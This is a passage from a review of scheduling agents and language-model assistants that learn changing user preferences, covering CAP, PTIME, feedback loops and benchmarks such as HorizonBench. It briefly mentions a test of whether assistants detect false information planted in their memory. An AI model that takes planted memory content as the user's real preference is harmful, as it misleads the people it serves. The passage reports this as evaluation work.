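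This discount reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because the discount depends on how full the calendar is, not on which hours are taken. The professor's classes fill half of her slots, so each afternoon proposal counts for at most half a vote. After 60 student meetings, the agent may still have 30 votes for afternoons and none for mornings.

Oh and Smith tested the method on a simulated organisation of four people. They scheduled a new series of meetings separately with the learned, true and random preferences, then scored each calendar by how well it satisfied the true preferences. The calendar made with the learned preferences scored within 0.04 of the one made with the true preferences and significantly better than the one made with random preferences.

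For trade-offs, Oh and Smith studied *bumping*, in which the user cancels or moves one meeting to make room for another. If the professor has five meetings and bumps one for a sixth, the agent learns that she was more willing to lose that meeting than any of the other five. They stored each comparison in both directions, so a single decision gave ten training examples. After 10 to 15 decisions, the best methods chose the same meeting as the simulated user 90% of the time. Decision trees, the method CAP used, got about 20% of the comparisons wrong, while the best methods got less than 10% wrong.

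These scores come from an easy case, because the simulated user always applied the same hidden formula and the agent already had the right values for each single preference. The split could help when a user's preferences change, though Oh and Smith didn't test this. If the professor's free hours change in January, the agent has to relearn only her hours and can keep what it knows about which meetings matter most.

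### Pointing out a contradiction to the user

Lin and Hsu's agent learned mainly from scheduling criteria that the user wrote for each activity, such as "not before nine" or "dislikes mornings", and used decision trees to generalise them to new activities. It also grouped activities into categories, so a preference about swimming could carry over to jogging.

When the user corrected a suggested preference, the agent moved its stored value part of the way towards the correction:

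new value = α × correction + (1 − α) × old value

The values run from 2 (highly preferred) to −2 (highly disliked), and α sets how fast they change. If α is 0.5 and the professor now highly dislikes an hour she once highly preferred, its value falls from 2 to 0, −1, −1.5 and −1.75 over four corrections. The agent used a similar formula to track how often the actual calendar went against a stated preference. If that happened too often, it suggested that the user drop the preference.

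Suppose the professor says she dislikes mornings but keeps booking them. With α at 0.2, four such bookings in a row raise the violation score from 0 to 0.59, so an agent with a threshold of 0.5 would ask her about it. The formula doesn't check whether she had any other hour free, so her afternoon class in the spring could trigger the alert even if she still dislikes mornings. A false alarm does little harm, however, because the agent asks her to decide.

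Lin and Hsu collected activities and criteria from two users, generated training examples from them, and added random errors. On examples held out for testing, their trees were right 86% to 99% of the time. They then changed 1,500 randomly generated restrictions and 1,500 preferences. On average, the agent needed two to five corrections to learn a changed restriction and three to six to learn a changed preference. For a weekly meeting, six corrections would take six weeks. The experiments did not cover the alerts, so they don't show how often the alerts would be right or whether users would find them helpful.

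### Confidence after a change

An agent's confidence is usually highest just before a change. Say the professor has always accepted her director's Friday invitations, and in January she decides to keep Fridays for writing. She doesn't put this in her calendar, so the MIT agent has no feature that could reveal it. Its five nearest cases are all acceptances at distance 1, and the nearest case with another reply is at distance 10. Its formula gives

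1 − (1/5) ÷ (10/1) = 0.98

If the professor lets the agent act alone above 0.9, it accepts the next Friday invitation without asking her. After she corrects it, the five nearest examples are four acceptances and one refusal, all at distance 1, and the confidence falls to 0.75. After a second refusal it falls to 0.33. The formula reacts quickly, unlike CAP's lifetime rule records, but only after the agent has made its most harmful mistake.

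Such mistakes also tend to cluster. An agent that takes 200 automatic actions a year and gets 95% of them right makes ten mistakes. If all ten fall among the 30 actions it takes in the first weeks of two semesters, a third of those actions are wrong, though accuracy for the year is still 95%. A threshold chosen from the yearly figure would then be too low in those weeks and higher than necessary later in the semester. One remedy is for the agent to stop acting automatically after a likely change and only make suggestions until it has again been right several times.

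The professor can correct the mistake only if she notices it. If she doesn't, and the program stores its own reply as one of her decisions, the mistaken acceptance becomes further evidence for accepting similar requests.

### Learning from its own suggestions

CAP and the MIT agent both treated an unchanged suggestion as the user's choice. A simple model shows how this can hide a change. The professor uses two rooms, and the agent always suggests the one that is more common in its recent records. In a share q of her bookings she leaves the suggestion alone without thinking about it. In the rest she chooses for herself and picks the old room with probability p. The old room's share of the record is

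q + (1 − q) × p

If she would choose the old room 60% of the time but accepts half of the agent's suggestions regardless of her preference, the old room appears in 80% of the recorded meetings. If her preference for it then falls to 40%, it still appears in 70% of them, so the agent keeps suggesting it and has a measured accuracy of 70%. The table gives the point at which the new room would become more common in the record.

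| Suggestions she leaves alone without thinking | The agent switches when her own choice of the old room falls below |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 20% | 38% |
| 40% | 17% |
| 50% | Never |

Since nobody measured q, the model gives only the direction of the effect. The effect is harmless if the professor really doesn't care which room she uses, and following the suggestion then saves her time. It is a problem if she would have cared had she looked.

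Ignoring every suggestion the user left unchanged would fail too, because only the corrections would remain, and a rule that was right nine times out of ten would appear to be always wrong. A better method is to leave the field blank in a random tenth of bookings and check the rules against what the user enters. For User A, this would give about 27 unprompted choices per field in a 17-week semester, each taking a few seconds.

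Language-model assistants can make a similar mistake when they save their own remarks to memory. An assistant might say that the user likes short meetings, and later treat the saved remark as a fact about the user. *CAPTURE* (2026) tests whether assistants can tell a real change of preference from false information planted in their memory. It avoids this mistake by counting only content from the user as evidence. That rule is sensible, but a user who replies "yes, fine" may be indifferent.

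### PTIME and the choice among ten schedules

Another way to get better evidence is to offer the user several options. The scheduling agent PTIME (Personalized Time Management) did this. SRI International, a research institute in California, built it as part of CALO, a large project on assistants that learn.

PTIME's designers wanted it to follow the user's changing needs, as Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Issues for a Personalized Time Management Assistant*, explained early in the project. They did not rely on observation alone. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues, in *A Preference Model for Over-Constrained Meeting Requests*, described a method for asking users about their preferences first, so that the agent started with something. These preferences fed a formula called a 2-order Choquet integral, which scores an option on several criteria and also on how well pairs of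 criteria do together:

score = sum of (weight × criterion) + sum over pairs of (pair weight × the lower of the two criteria)

Suppose the criteria are a convenient hour and leaving other meetings in place, each with a weight of 0.3, plus a pair weight of 0.4 that applies to the lower of the two ratings. An option rated 0.8 and 0.2 scores 0.24 + 0.06 + 0.08 = 0.38, while one rated 0.5 on both scores 0.15 + 0.15 + 0.20 = 0.50. The two options would tie under an equally weighted sum, but this user prefers the balanced one.

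*Evaluating a Knowledge-Based Scheduling Assistant* (Yorke-Smith, 2018) describes how people used PTIME. The user typed a request such as "next tues afternoon with nigel and kim", and PTIME typically showed ten possible schedules, some that scored well under its current model and some chosen to be different. It then updated the model by comparing the schedule the user picked with the ones they passed over.

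Offering several varied options helps with two of the problems above. The options all face the same constraints on the same day, so the user's choice is better evidence of preference than a calendar entry alone. The variety also lets the user reveal a change that a single default would have hidden. But the agent still learns only about options it has shown, and people may pick from the top of a list out of convenience.

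The evaluation of PTIME went less smoothly. In the yearly CALO Test, people used the system for a week in a special location, with guidance on what to include, such as scheduling a certain number of meetings. An independent evaluator then put questions to two versions of the system, one that had learned during the week and one with the learning removed, such as how they would rank five possible times for a particular meeting. The evaluator had a list of about 60 question types for time management, and chose nine in the project's second year and two more in the third.

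The scoring made the effect of learning hard to see. For ranking questions the score was

(rank correlation + 1) × 2

where the correlation runs from −1 to 1. A ranking unrelated to the right answer therefore earned 2 points out of 4, which left at most 2 points for learning to add. On a question with two possible answers, asked in three versions, a program that always gave the same answer had a three in eight chance of getting exactly two right. That was enough to beat the target for the version that learned. The participants also came from SRI itself, for legal reasons.

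A week of data can't include a change of semester, so the test measured how fast PTIME learned but not whether it kept up with changes in users' behaviour. Yorke-Smith concluded that the project had paid too little attention to whether people found the technology useful and usable, and that some questions could only be answered through use in a real workplace. Weber and Yorke-Smith (2009), in *Designing for Usability of an Adaptive Time Management Assistant*, later studied how the intended users scheduled meetings and wanted to be reminded of them, and the team redesigned the system in response. Berry, Gervasio and colleagues (2011), in *PTIME*, evaluated how useful people thought it was. Perceived usefulness affects whether people keep using an agent, but it can't show whether the agent has learned the right preferences.

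### Testing in the order things happened

A test of a learning agent should use only what the agent could have known at the time. Many machine-learning tests pick test cases at random, so the program can train on events that happened after the ones it has to predict. Suppose the professor moves offices after the 80th of 100 student meetings. If 20 meetings are held out at random, the program will train on about 16 of the 20 in the new office. A program that can use the date will learn the move and get nearly every test meeting right. If it trains on the first 80 meetings and predicts the last 20, it will get none right. An agent that keeps learning will be wrong at first and then recover, but only a test that replays the meetings in order, like those of CAP and Blum, can show this.

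Order alone isn't enough, because if the user's preferences change in every test, a program that always assumes a change will score well, though it would be tiresome in real life. *Adaptive Personalization Under Preference Epistemic Uncertainty* (2026) guards against this by giving about a tenth of its invented users no changes at all. For the others, it makes sure that at least three later conversations involve the preference that changed. Otherwise the preference might never come up again, and a program that had missed the change would score just as well.

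The result should also generalise to new people, since *CAPTURE* trains on 288 users and keeps 96 others for the final test, while CAP's records cover two. *CAPTURE* includes several forms of preference drift: a sudden switch, a gradual shift over three to five pieces of evidence, a return to an earlier preference, and two preferences that hold in different settings. In the last form, neither preference has changed. If the professor wants short meetings with students and long ones with collaborators, an agent that keeps replacing one preference with the other will often be wrong.

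### Language-model assistants and changing preferences

A language model needs far fewer examples than CAP did to be useful. In the *PEARL* tests by Li and colleagues, GPT-5 was right on 58% of first decisions and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 70%, well above chance. These rough figures suggest that a model can guess a lot from general knowledge of which meetings people tend to think important.

The models then failed to improve on this start. Giving a small model, Qwen3-8B, the last 20 rounds of decisions instead of fewer made little consistent difference. The error rate of an agent that kept notes in a memory rose by about 16% between the first and last quarters of the year. The users' priorities were fixed, so drift can't explain these results.

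*HorizonBench* (Li, Paranjape and colleagues, 2026), by a different team, directly tests how assistants handle changing preferences. In its example, a user likes to discuss philosophy through Socratic questioning. She becomes a chief executive and now prefers direct advice, but never says so. Later she asks whether it is better to be respected or liked. An assistant that answers with more questions is correctly remembering a preference she no longer has.

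The test has 4,245 questions about 360 simulated users, each with six months of conversation averaging about 163,000 tokens (the pieces of words that a model processes). Each question offers five replies, only one of which fits the user's current preference. If that preference has changed, one of the wrong replies usually fits the old preference.

All 25 models were less accurate on preferences that had changed than on unchanged ones. When they were wrong, all 25 picked the outdated reply more than 25% of the time, the rate expected if errors were spread evenly, and for 23 the difference was statistically significant. The best, Claude Opus 4.5, was right 52.8% of the time. Ten scored below the 20% expected from guessing.

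There are several reasons to be cautious about the low scores. The researchers kept only questions that five models had all answered wrongly without seeing the conversations, so a model that ignored the history would probably do worse than chance. Newer models have since come out. In some histories, the user mentions the life event but never shows the new preference. Becoming a chief executive doesn't necessarily make someone prefer direct advice, so a careful human reader would also have to guess. The share of errors in which a model chose the outdated reply is therefore better evidence than overall accuracy, because a reader can at least suspect that the old preference no longer holds.

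The 1990s problem recurs here, but CAP held on to old rules because it had too few new examples, while these models had the whole history. Two of the newest models did no better when given only the relevant conversations, so finding the information wasn't the main obstacle. Giving the models only the most recent turns, much like CAP's training window, lowered accuracy for every model. So did two standard ways of searching the history for relevant passages. With Mem0, a program that stores facts about the user, the models only matched their accuracy with the full history.

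Correcting the agent has become easier. Adding one sentence that stated the change raised the accuracy of the two models at the ends of the range by 11 and 22 points. Telling CAP that the professor had moved offices would have meant editing its rules or waiting for new bookings. *ScheduleMe* (Wijerathne, Nimasha and colleagues, 2025) describes an assistant for Google Calendar that takes instructions in ordinary language, so a user can state a change like any other request. Even so, adding the largest gain to the best score gives only about 75%.

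Other tests also leave the change unannounced. *VitaBench 2.0* (2026) spreads the signs of a new preference over many conversations and actions, and signals the end of an old one through explicit rejection or declining interest. An agent that learns from actions has particular trouble detecting declining interest, because a habit that stops produces no new examples. This wasn't a problem for CAP, which made suggestions only when somebody was already booking a meeting, but it is for an agent that books the professor's weekly lunch without being asked.

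Some researchers have returned to observation on a much larger scale. *Learning Next Action Predictors from Human-Computer Interaction* (2026) predicts what people will do next from recordings of their computer use. In one case, a user switched back and forth between a cricket match and a dashboard of machine-learning experiments. One prediction of the next eight actions scored 0.72. Another, which had the user ending on YouTube comments instead of the dashboard, scored 0.52. This partial credit is fairer than CAP's exact matching, but it still measures predictions against what the user did. An assistant that acted on a perfect prediction would open the match, which the user might not want during work.

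### Watching the user or asking

One reason to learn by watching users is that people describe their own preferences poorly. Lin and Hsu cite psychological research in which people preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A user may also say that she dislikes an hour and then book it every week even when other hours are free. Watching her reveals the contradiction, takes none of her time, and picks up habits she has never put into words.

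An accurate record of behaviour can still be a poor guide to what the user wants. The professor's autumn calendar would mislead an agent however long it watched, because the records did not include the reason for her afternoon schedule. More observation helps only if it includes days when she had a real choice, or if the agent records her alternatives.

An agent can learn the reason for a user's behaviour directly by asking. One answer can replace weeks of corrections and cover a change before it affects the user's behaviour. But users have to remember to report changes, questions interrupt them, and they may answer wrongly for the reasons Lin and Hsu give. An agent that asked about everything would leave users to supply all the information themselves.

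How often to ask depends on how likely a change is, and *HorizonBench* includes some data on this from real people. Li, Paranjape and colleagues surveyed 160 participants seven times over 13 weeks. Before a planned new experience, each person rated six preferences that it might affect, then rated them again two weeks later. In 17.5% of 470 cases, between two and five of the six ratings moved by at least three points on a seven-point scale. Some of this movement would probably have happened anyway, since people don't give the same rating every time. The survey suggests that most events leave preferences much as they were, so an agent that discarded its memory after each one would usually lose good information.

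On these figures, the chance that a particular one of the six preferences changed in this way is between 6% and 15%. Suppose a question takes the professor 15 seconds and, as in the made-up example earlier, a wrong suggestion takes her five seconds longer than a right one and a wrong automatic booking wastes ten minutes. If the agent only makes suggestions and needs three mistakes to learn of a change, she loses at most about two seconds on average when it doesn't ask, so asking isn't worthwhile. If the agent books rooms by itself, even one booking after the event wastes 35 to 88 seconds on average, so it should ask first.

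The same agent can therefore watch while it is only advising and ask before it acts. Watching can also help it choose its questions. In Lin and Hsu's design, the agent raises the mismatch with the user when the calendar conflicts with a stated preference. Testing that combination on real people would take a longer study than most, because a professor's timetable may not change for four months. The user study in *CAPTURE* had 40 participants for two to three weeks each.
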